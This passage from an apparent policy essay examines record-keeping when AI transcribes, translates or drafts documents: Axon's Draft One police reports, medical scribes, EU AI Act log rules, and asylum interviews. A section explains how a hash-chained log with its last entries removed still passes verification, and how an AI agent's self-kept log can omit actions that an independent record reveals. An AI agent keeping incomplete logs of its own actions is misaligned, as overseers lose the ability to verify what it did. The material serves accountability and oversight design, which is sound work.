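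For the man with the coat, a program that saved the audio, the Spanish transcript and the English translation could be safer than an unrecorded sworn interpreter, even if the program made the same mistake. His new lawyer would find "Pretendía pagar" next to "I was pretending to pay", and a Spanish speaker could explain the error to her within minutes. If the program had also misheard him, she would need the audio to find out.

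## AI-written police reports and clinical notes

Officers in some American police departments now use AI to draft reports from their body-camera audio. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the draft said the officer had turned into a frog. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts this incident but treats it as the safest kind of error, because nobody would approve the report. It describes a more worrying error, in which a report says a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached toward it.

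The best-known of these products is Draft One, from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

### From body camera to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how an officer produces a report with the software. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft. He chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether he made an arrest, and picks a length of up to about 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and he can type or dictate them. A language model then writes the narrative, normally in the first person as though the officer had written it, and leaves bracketed gaps for missing information. He edits the text, types his name under a statement that he has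 reviewed it, and submits it or copies it into the department's own system.

The model works from the transcript, so it can't mention a smell of alcohol unless somebody mentioned it aloud. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see and to repeat back what people tell them. This helps when the street is noisy, but it also puts more of the officer's wording into the transcript. If an officer repeats an answer slightly wrong and the other person doesn't correct it, the microphone records the wrong version most clearly. Draft One also handles only English, and Axon tells officers who can translate to do so out loud. If the man with the coat spoke another language, the report would rely on the officer's translation of his words.

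Departments that use Draft One can switch on several checks. The software can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which the officer must delete before submitting the report. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, though moving words around counts as changing them. Both checks make it harder to submit a draft unread, but an officer can pass them without listening to the recording.

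An officer checking an AI-drafted report may be unable to listen to the recording. When an administrator creates a new type of user account, its default settings allow access to transcripts but not recordings. An officer with such an account could check the draft only against the transcript, which may contain the same mistake.

Supervisors also read reports, but they may not know which ones need more care. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study in which Ian Adams and colleagues asked 92 experienced supervisors to assess 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but they did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. Their ratings are only a rough measure of accuracy, since a reader without the footage can judge little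 more than whether a report seems accurate.

### Why Axon didn't keep the drafts

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version, so once the officer had copied the text and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the officer had written.

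An Axon product manager had said in a filmed discussion that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure here means handing over material the defence might use. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report.

EFF answered that a word-processed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. If the final version contains a false statement, the officer can blame the software, and no record exists to contradict him. This seems right, and a record would also help an honest officer who wants to prove that a bad sentence came from the software.

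Axon's worry has some merit, though. An officer who corrects ten of the AI's mistakes in a draft has done his job well, but a defence lawyer could read all ten to the jury as if the officer had made them. A department that keeps drafts needs some protection against this.

EFF also had trouble establishing who had used the product. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce a list of their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because each carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon, however, told a Colorado department that it tracked internally which reports used Draft One. An Axon (2025) document also describes comparing the AI drafts with the final reports officers submitted and storing the resulting assessments.

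Some of EFF's criticism is now out of date. By May 2026, Axon's guide described a report on usage across a whole department and a setting that keeps the original draft. Axon leaves the setting off by default so that departments do not start storing drafts before they have updated their policies. These are the layers that a dispute about a Draft One report might need:

| Layer | What it contains | What happens to it |
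|---|---|---|
| Audio | What the microphone picked up | The department keeps it as evidence until its retention period ends |
| Transcript | The software's version of the words | Officers can open it beside the recording |
| Officer's added details | Facts he typed or dictated before the draft | Axon does not store them, and the log notes only whether he gave any |
| AI draft | The narrative before he edited it | The department keeps it only if it turns on the setting |
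| Edits | His changes, in order | Axon does not save the edited versions |
| Signed report | The version he vouches for | It goes into the department's records |

The missing edits matter less than they seem to, because anyone with the first draft and the signed report can compare them and see what changed overall, though not whether the officer wrote something and then removed it. Nothing can replace the details the officer added. Axon encourages officers to treat these details as "an informal memo for your eyes only", and the software then rewrites them and blends them with material from the recording, so a reader of the draft can't separate the two.

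### What California requires

Axon built the retention setting because of new legislation. California enacted SB 524 in October 2025. The law, reproduced in CalMatters (2025), covers systems that draft reports from body-camera or dashboard recordings or turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. The legal summary *SB 524* gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

Police departments must have a policy requiring AI-written reports to name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part". The officer must sign to verify that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". Axon's default statement has the officer declare only that he believes the report accurately represents his recollection. An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything down may come to remember the incident as the draft describes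 it.

The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used to create the report.

The law also partly addresses Axon's worry about disclosure. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. A defence lawyer can still point out the software's mistakes in a draft, but will have trouble presenting them as the officer's earlier account.

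Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Police departments said that the software saved officers significant time and that some of its reports were better than those officers wrote alone, according to KVPR (2025), a California radio station. EFF found the evidence on time savings mixed.

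An earlier version of the bill would have required departments to keep every draft. Keeping only the first is sensible, for the reason given above. The law's other gaps are harder to defend. It requires the department to identify the footage but not to keep it, so the audit trail may point to a recording that somebody has lawfully deleted. It also doesn't mention the transcript or the details the officer typed in. Its definition of AI concerns recordings and dictated reports, so it may not cover an officer's use of an ordinary chatbot to process typed notes.

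It could also be unclear which version counts as the "first draft", which the law defines as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An officer using Draft One can ask for a shorter version, or discard the draft, add details and generate another. Axon's guide describes saving the version the officer reviewed before inserting it into the report, but does not explain what happens to a draft the officer rejected. The defence would want the rejected draft if it was the only one without a disputed sentence.

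### How the law works in practice

A California department that uses Draft One has to change the default setting to comply. A second setting automatically deletes drafts along with the footage they came from, and turning it on would break the law if the department keeps reports longer than footage. Axon warns departments not to use it in that situation. According to Axon's guide, the system also deletes the whole original draft when staff black out part of a narrative to seal it, unless somebody has downloaded the draft first.

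Some departments have avoided these problems by not using the software. The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued on 31 December, told staff that the department had not authorised any generative AI program for writing reports. McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that by July 2026 the department was asking for information about such programs.

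Utah's law, passed before California's, requires a report written with generative AI to disclose this and requires its author to certify having checked it for accuracy, but it does not require anyone to keep the first draft. Defence lawyers in Utah can therefore learn that AI helped write a report, but not which sentences it wrote. The disclosure is still useful because it gives lawyers a reason to request the footage and, as the Palm Beach search showed, makes the reports easy to find. When California's governor signed SB 524, EFF called it "a good first step" and hoped other states would go further.

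Many places have no such rule. Police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence in August 2026, and SmarterArticles notes that no Wyoming law specifically requires them to disclose that use or keep the original draft. In Michigan, Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) describes short-staffed departments turning to Draft One, which Axon claims can halve the time a report takes. Prosecutors can also set their own terms, and those in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police they would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance.

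### A sentence the suspect denies

Suppose an officer stops a woman on a stolen bicycle. His signed report, drafted with an AI system like Draft One, includes the line "She stated that she knew the bicycle was stolen." She denies saying this. The charge depends on what she knew, so the sentence matters about as much as "I was pretending to pay" did.

The sentence could have got into the report in several ways. She may have said it. The transcript may be missing the "never" from "I never knew it was stolen". The officer may have said "So you knew it was stolen", and she may have answered "yeah" to show she was listening, which EFF worries the software could treat as a confession. Or the officer may have added the sentence himself, either in the details he gave the software beforehand or while editing.

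| What survives | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Signed report | The officer vouched for the sentence |
| Report and AI draft | Whether the sentence appeared before or after he started editing |
| Report, draft and transcript | Whether the draft departed from the software's own version of the conversation |
| Report and audio | Whether she said it while the camera was recording |
| All of these, with the officer's added details | Usually both what she said and how the sentence got into the report |

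She needs the audio most. If she says "I never knew" on the recording, her lawyer has little need for the draft. The draft alone could mislead a court, because the software may have written something false and the officer may have later added something true.

A transcript is a poor substitute for the recording. *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan in which prosecutors supplied an AI-generated transcript of an interview after an arrest. In the transcript, the suspect said, "But I need to have an attorney here." This looked like a request for a lawyer, and the questioning had continued without one. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard the suspect ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" American courts require a suspect to ask for a lawyer unambiguously, so the difference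 between "but" and "do" could decide whether police had to stop questioning him. The software's mistake favoured the defendant, so checking the audio helped the prosecution.

The other layers matter when the sentence is not in the audio. The officer might explain that the woman said it before he turned the camera on. If the sentence is missing from the AI draft, his explanation is at least possible, because he could have added it from memory. If it is in the draft, and the log shows that he gave the software no extra details, his explanation is doubtful, because the software had no record of that conversation unless he had entered it in another part of the report. Most likely the software misinterpreted something on the recording, and he failed to notice.

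But if the log shows that the officer did add details, the draft proves very little. He may have typed what the woman told him or something she never said, and the system did not keep his words. A few lines of saved text would show what he typed, though not whether it was true. Under SB 524, the woman would get the draft, the officer's name and the identity of the recording, but not those lines.

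Even where the audio has already proved her right, the draft can help other people by showing whether the software or the officer was responsible. If the software turned her "yeah" into a confession, it may have done the same with other suspects' words, and their lawyers will want to check. If the officer added the sentence, they will want to look at his other reports.

### Medical notes without the recording

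Doctors use similar systems, often called ambient scribes. A microphone records the conversation with the patient, software transcribes it, and a language model writes a note that the doctor edits and signs. The layers are much the same as in a police report, but here the recording tends to go missing instead of the language model's draft.

In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said*, the Associated Press (2024) described a medical transcription tool from the company Nabla that was based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Nabla deleted the original audio for what it called "data safety reasons", so a patient or doctor who doubted a transcript had no recording to check it against.

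Whisper was known to invent speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it in 2023 on more than 13,000 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained passages that did not exist in any form in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or made up facts about somebody. When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. It invented more for speakers with aphasia, whose recordings contained longer stretches without speech.

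Those figures describe software from 2023 and should not be applied to current products. The finding about silence is still relevant to medical visits, because patients who are ill, upset or searching for a word also pause. The one percent figure was a rate per short clip, and a medical visit contains many clips' worth of speech.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) later examined the next step, in which a language model turns the transcript into a note. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written in 18 experimental set-ups. The rate was 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions, and changing the instructions and the workflow reduced serious errors. The clinicians checked the notes against transcripts, so these rates leave out mistakes in the transcripts.

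Clinics have good reasons not to keep every recording. A patient may mention an affair, a relative's illness or a crime, little of which belongs in the note, and the theft of such recordings would do far more damage than the theft of an appointment list. European data-protection law also allows organisations to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as they need it. But the rule does not specify what they may need it for, and checking a disputed note is a legitimate purpose, so a clinic does not have to delete the audio as soon as the software has processed it.

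The doctor's signature is a better safeguard than the officer's, because the doctor and the patient usually both want the note to be accurate. Still, a doctor signing notes at the end of a long day may not remember whether a patient said "fifteen" or "fifty" milligrams. Other people also use the note later to make decisions. If it wrongly records that a woman with a back injury can lift her grandson without pain, an official may refuse her disability benefits.

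In the United States, HIPAA's health privacy rules let her ask the clinic to amend the note. The clinic may refuse if it considers the note accurate and complete, and she may then add a statement of disagreement to her file. If the audio were available, someone could listen to what she said about her grandson. Without it, the clinic would be relying on the doctor's memory of a conversation that may have taken place months earlier, and the benefits official would have a signed medical note and a patient who disputes it.

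## The logs that the EU AI Act requires

A patient who disputes her medical note would be better off if the law required the clinic's software to keep a record of the conversation. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires automatic logs only from AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission, which helps enforce the Act, does not think tools that only transcribe or translate are usually high-risk.

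### Which tools count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in policing, asylum and the administration of justice. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only prepares material that a person will assess.

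The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. The examples below come from two Commission pages that accompany the draft, *Migration, asylum and border control management* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the tool does | How the Commission classifies it |
|---|---|
| Transcribes asylum interviews, translates the transcripts or writes neutral summaries | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
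| Highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Looks for discrepancies that bear on an applicant's credibility | High-risk |
| Infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech | High-risk |
| Transcribes court hearings for the case file | Outside the high-risk category |
| Summarises court transcripts or picks out the key arguments for a judge | Possibly high-risk |

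The Commission accepts that errors in a court transcript may affect fundamental rights. It still excludes transcription software from Annex III, which covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, because the software only turns speech into text. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, likewise excludes purely ancillary administrative tools. The Commission's reading of the Act is fair, but a tool can change a case without analysing anything. In *U.S. v. Smith*, the program transcribed "do" as "but", which made it look as though a suspect had asked for a lawyer when he had not.

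An asylum tool loses its exemption by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". Language models do this by accident, as when one changed "its" nuclear programme to North Korea's. If such accidents count, few AI translators could safely claim the exemption, but almost all could if only deliberate features count. The second reading is more likely, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose.

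The exempt tools could also do harm when used together. In Riad Aymo's case, software that highlights differences would have put "escaped" beside "released" without checking either word against the Oromo. A caseworker would have seen a contradiction that two interpreters had created. Elsewhere in its asylum examples, the Commission advises classifying modules that work together by their joint purpose, so a single product that translated and compared statements might not be exempt. An office that bought the two tools separately would have a better argument for not logging their use.

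A company that relies on the exemption must still write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified the registration but kept both duties. An applicant's lawyer could learn from the database that a tool exists, but not what it did with the applicant's answers.

### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late.

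Many systems will have longer to comply. Article 111(2) of the Act generally exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An asylum office that installs a high-risk system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for almost three years without the logs that the Act requires.

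### What the log must contain, and for how long

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, or monitoring its operation, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. These purposes do not include helping a person challenge a decision.

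Suppose the man with the coat had testified through a translation system that had to keep such a log. An entry might read "10:14:07, Spanish to English, one sentence, no fault detected". This entry records an event and would help an engineer count sentences and crashes. It contains neither the original sentence nor the translation, so his lawyer could learn from it that the system had detected no fault, but not that it had mistranslated him.

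The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Article 12(3) requires those systems to log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists these details without saying that they apply only to biometric systems, so readers could expect them from every high-risk system. The Act requires systems to keep part of the source for a face match because somebody may need to look at the picture again. The same reasoning applies to a disputed sentence, but the Act has no equivalent requirement for one.

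Developers may log more than the minimum. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference, says current logs typically include inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors. It argues that these logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to check what. This is an argument about what the law should mean, and no court has adopted it. For a disputed translation, having the inputs and outputs would already be a big improvement.

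It would still matter which input the system logged. If a speech translator mistranscribed *pagar* as *pegar* and logged only the text it then translated, the log would show the wrong verb as the input.

Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change this period. The 2026 amendments did not change Articles 12, 19 or 26.

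Six months is short for a legal dispute. Arben Kuqo's asylum hearing resumed almost seven months after the session with the disputed interpreter, and Victor Ponce needed a recording that was ten years old. An asylum office would struggle to argue that six months is appropriate for a system whose output may still be disputed on appeal, but the log would already be gone by the time the applicant raised this objection.

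None of these articles entitles her to a copy. Article 21 lets the competent authorities request logs from the provider, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority. An authority that took up her complaint could read the log, but its job is to check whether the system complies with the Act, not to decide her asylum claim again.

In asylum cases, the audio recording that EU law now requires fills much of this gap, whether or not the translation tool is high-risk, but criminal suspects have no guarantee of a recording.

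### Getting an explanation or a copy

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of most types of high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

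An asylum office could fully comply with Article 86 by telling an applicant that software compared her two interviews, that she had first claimed to have escaped and later to have been released, and that the caseworker therefore disbelieved her. She would then know which word was wrong, but she would still need the recording to prove it. If the office had used only an exempt translation tool, Article 86 would not entitle her even to this explanation.

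The office also gives its explanation after the decision, when it has a reason to defend itself. American courts deal with this risk by judging a public agency on "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". An official who explains a refusal months later may sincerely remember better reasons than the ones that led to it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does include a right to contest, but for a different kind of decision. Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest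 the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

A caseworker who reads an AI translation and then refuses asylum has made the decision herself, so Article 22 of the GDPR will usually not apply. An applicant might cite the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as itself a decision where lenders relied heavily on it. A caseworker who knows no Oromo depends on the English translation at least as heavily as a lender depends on a score. But a court would probably see an important difference, because a score evaluates a person and a translation is only supposed to convey what the person said.

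The right to contest therefore covers an applicant whom a machine refused without any human involvement but, oddly, not one whom a conscientious official refused because a machine had misreported what the applicant said.

Article 15 of the GDPR may be more useful to her, although it does not mention contesting anything. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Her recorded answers and their translations should normally qualify because they are about her. The Court of Justice has also applied the article to logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), it held that a bank's customer could find out when and why staff had looked up his data, though not normally who they were.

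She can get only what the organisation has kept. National law can also restrict access. A separate directive covers police work and gives the authorities more grounds to refuse.

### What makes a decision reviewable

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh propose a method for deciding which records to keep. As Brandes (2026) describes it in *Record Sufficiency*, the method divides an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For each stage, an organisation identifies the records needed to review individual decisions and the process as a whole. The information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use it.

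An event log covers mainly the decision-making stage. If an asylum office used an AI translator, the commissioning records would show whether anyone had tested it on Oromo before buying it. Judge Miller wanted similar information about the Lionbridge interpreter's skill but did not get it. The investigation records would show whether other applicants had complained about the same word.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh did not prescribe a format for the records. Brandes proposes one for recording a single decision. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, judge how far to rely on it, work through the decision again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it.

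Brandes then tested how much of this a program can check, using 164 variants of three invented records, each variant with one deliberate defect. The basic check, which compares a record with a template, caught every variant with a required field missing and none of the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Brandes wrote further checks, but a false record passed all of them.

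The test used invented records about things like an image released for a campaign, so it does not show how often real offices leave fields blank. Brandes also looked at 25 real statements from online platforms about content they had restricted. The public database that holds these statements has no field for how to challenge the decision, or for three other items the proposal calls for. Only two of the 25 statements covered any of the four in free text. The platforms may still have informed their users, because EU law separately requires them to explain the available remedies.

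The finding about false records matters most for interpreted speech. "The defendant admitted that he was pretending to pay" is specific, complete and easy to understand, and it would meet a template's requirements. Brandes concludes that only something outside a record can establish that the record is true. For the man with the coat, that would be his own voice saying "Pretendía pagar".

### A shortened log that passes its check

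A log can also mislead through what is missing from it. Integrity means that nobody has altered a record's entries, and completeness means that no relevant entry is missing. The "tamper-proof" logs that vendors often advertise have integrity at best, and they can still be incomplete.

A hash chain is a common way to protect a log's integrity. A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

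In a simplified example, an AI system interprets an asylum interview and writes five log entries, and a number stands for the content of each entry. The system calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | What it records | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
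|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interview begins | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | The official asks how the applicant left detention | 47 | 3 × 12 + 47 = 83 | 83 |
| 3 | The system renders the answer as "I escaped" | 30 | 3 × 83 + 30 = 279 | 79 |
| 4 | The applicant says there has been a misunderstanding | 85 | 3 × 79 + 85 = 322 | 22 |
| 5 | The system renders the new answer as "They released me" | 61 | 3 × 22 + 61 = 127 | 27 |

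An auditor can detect both altered and missing entries by repeating the calculations and comparing the results with the stored fingerprints. If someone has changed the number in entry 3 to 31, the auditor gets 80 instead of 79. If someone has removed entry 4 and left the rest unchanged, the auditor calculates 3 × 79 + 61 = 298 for entry 5 and gets 98, but the stored fingerprint is 27.

Now suppose entries 4 and 5 are both gone. The auditor calculates 12, 83 and 79, and all three match, so the log passes. The last remaining statement on the subject is "I escaped". When the applicant later testifies that the guards released him, he will seem to have changed his story.

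Real hash functions don't solve this problem, even though their fingerprints are so long that nobody can practically find a different entry with the same one. Each entry is linked only to the one before it, so nothing in entry 3 depends on whether entry 4 ever existed. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own software, a privacy filter for AI assistants that watch a shared screen. The software's check accepts a log that is missing its last entries, and even an empty log. A crash or a partial export could also shorten a log without anyone being dishonest.

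One remedy is to give the final fingerprint to somebody else. If the applicant's lawyer leaves the interview with the number 27, the lawyer can later tell that a log ending in 79 is incomplete. The lawyer could also tell if someone had cut entry 4 and recalculated entry 5 to match, because that log would end in 98.

But the system may never have recorded the applicant's objection. Then the log would contain only entries 1, 2, 3 and 5 from the start, and its final fingerprint would be 98. The lawyer would leave with that fingerprint, and every later check would match it.

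### Checking the log against another record

Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* why a better chain cannot close this last gap. Suppose two histories produce identical logs, but the log is complete in one and omits an event in the other. No method that reads only the log can tell which history occurred, so an honest auditor has to answer that the question is undecidable.

In Zhao's main example, a firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to send emails. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes its check, and lists three emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, delivered four from the agent's account. The gateway's record is useful because the agent doesn't control it, but it doesn't show who sent the email missing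 from the log, since a person may have used the same account.

The example is invented, but Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, but a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

In an interview, an ordinary audio recorder could serve the same purpose as the gateway, provided the translation system has no control over it. If the applicant objects on the recording and the log has no matching entry, the log is incomplete. The recorder can also fail, but a crash in the translation software would not stop it.

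Zhao also wants people to decide what they are checking before they open any records. They should name the rule, the period and actions it covers, the records that would settle the question, who writes those records, and what would count as passing. "Our system keeps complete logs" is too vague to test, but a single unlogged answer would refute the claim that "the system logged every answer that the applicant gave on 3 March, judged against the room recording."

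The person who complains has less to prove, because one authentic exception refutes a claim about a whole interview, while confirming the claim takes evidence that would have revealed any exception. An applicant who says that the system mistranslated one answer needs a good record of that answer and may not care that ten minutes are missing elsewhere, but an office that says nothing went wrong needs a record of the whole interview.

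Zhao did not test the method on a real organisation, and the method does not settle questions of meaning. Comparing a log with a recording can show that an answer reached the official, but checking whether it was translated correctly still requires someone who knows both languages and can translate it again.

### Standards for logs and for AI agents

Because Article 12 is so general, technical standards may determine what most companies log. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. According to Zhao, the European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval on 29 September 2026. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970, had been at the final-draft stage since August. If either standard requires systems to log the text they receive and produce, it will do more for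 contestability than Article 12 does.

Drafts for AI agents are more developed in some ways. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao points out that its list of minimum log entries includes the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Suppose an agent fills in a benefits claim for a man and enters his yearly income as his monthly income. A log that meets the minimum could show that the agent submitted the form but omit the income figure that cost him his benefits. OWASP, a software-security organisation, does advise developers to log such details.

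The draft also distinguishes clicking "confirm" in an agent's own window from authorising an action. Zhao proposes that a separate server record each approval and exactly what it covers. That record would prove what the person approved, but not that he understood it. He might, for example, have approved a form in a language he cannot read. The same problem arose with Efren Diaz, who told the judge that he understood.

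Guidance on agents often refers to auditability, the principle that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Google's guidance on secure agents recommends logging inputs, the tools an agent used, the settings it gave them, its outputs and, where feasible, its intermediate reasoning. It also warns that these logs need protection because they can contain sensitive information. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) suggests giving users a ledger of the agent's actions that they can inspect.

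A log this detailed would contain most of the information needed in a dispute about an agent. But when a benefits office runs the agent, the office is the user and decides who counts as an authorised party, so a claimant whose income the agent got wrong may be neither a user nor an authorised party.

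## What an AI-mediated exchange must leave on record

A log of an AI agent's actions is little use to a claimant who is not allowed to read it. She needs a record with the right contents and a practical way to use it. The disputes described so far suggest eight things an office should keep and four conditions without which the record may be worthless to her. A hypothetical asylum interview shows what each is for.

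A Nicaraguan woman tells an asylum officer, through an AI interpreter, that police held her for eleven days after a protest. The officer asks how her detention ended. She answers "Me soltaron" ("They released me"), but the noise of a scraping chair drowns out the end of the verb. The speech-recognition software transcribes this as "Me solté" ("I got loose"), and the translation software turns it into "I escaped". Her written application said that the police released her. A caseworker who was not in the room concludes that she has changed her story and refuses her claim.

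### Eight things to keep

The person's own words matter most, in the form in which she produced them. Victor Ponce could undo his plea because his court had kept the tape, while in *Cunningham* nobody could find out what the complainant had really answered. The right form depends on the exchange. For the trooper's question to Omar Cruz-Zamora it is the typed text, and for YR's letter it is the Arabic original. A signed interview needs video because, as the EUAA's *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (2025) points out, the audio contains only the interpreter's version. The guide also warns that noise cancellation may remove hesitations and other sounds, so an office should keep the unprocessed audio.

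*Cruz-Zamora* also shows why the office needs the rendering exactly as the officer received it. A live AI interpreter may produce several versions of one sentence. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. The systems revised their on-screen text while the speaker was still talking, but Ding scored only the final text. Scoring only the final text is reasonable when comparing quality, but an asylum officer may base the next question on wording that the system replaces a second later.

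Both languages need timestamps from the same clock. In Mihail Lujan's case, the judges could tell that the police intern had given nine answers without hearing one, because a video kept every question and answer in order. The times should come from the recorder, not the speech-recognition software. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports several errors in the times that such software attached to words.

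Their study also gives a good reason to save the text passed between steps. They ran a variant of OpenAI's Whisper on clear recordings of thirteen young British men with regional accents and checked the results by hand. About 10% of the transcript content was wrong. When the software replaced one word or phrase with another, it changed the meaning 88.5% of the time, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Just over a quarter of the replacements changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like the original. "Me solté" is exactly this kind of mistake, though the percentages come from one system and one small group of English speakers and may not apply to a Spanish asylum interview.

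From the saved text, an engineer would know to check the speech recognition instead of the translation. In Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza's traffic stop, it could have shown whether the app misrecognized "Kentucky". As Ding also cautions, a transcript on the screen may not be the text the system translated, so the log should identify the text the translation software received, or note that there was none.

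Judge Miller wanted to know how good the Lionbridge interpreter was. An AI system's quality depends on its version and on the kind of speech. In Ding's tests, the best system reached the upper human range on a prepared speech, but no system came near the stronger humans on an unscripted interview, which is much closer to how an asylum applicant speaks. The log should therefore name the model version, the languages selected, and any instructions or word lists. Recording these details takes little effort. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis program that saves its version, model and settings in a short file for every run.

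People also change the text. The EUAA sensibly wants officials to correct automatic transcripts, but an asylum office should also keep the version the software produced, as California requires for police reports. If the interviewing officer expands "I escaped" to "I escaped from the police station", the file should contain both versions, the officer's name and the time of the change.

Riad Aymo could trace the Board's doubts to particular mistranslations because the Board had given written reasons. When AI summarises the evidence, it is harder to know what a decision-maker relied on. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, have had a tool that summarises interview transcripts, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were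 inaccurate or incomplete, and the Home Office had to remove them. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries the tool wrote between April and July.

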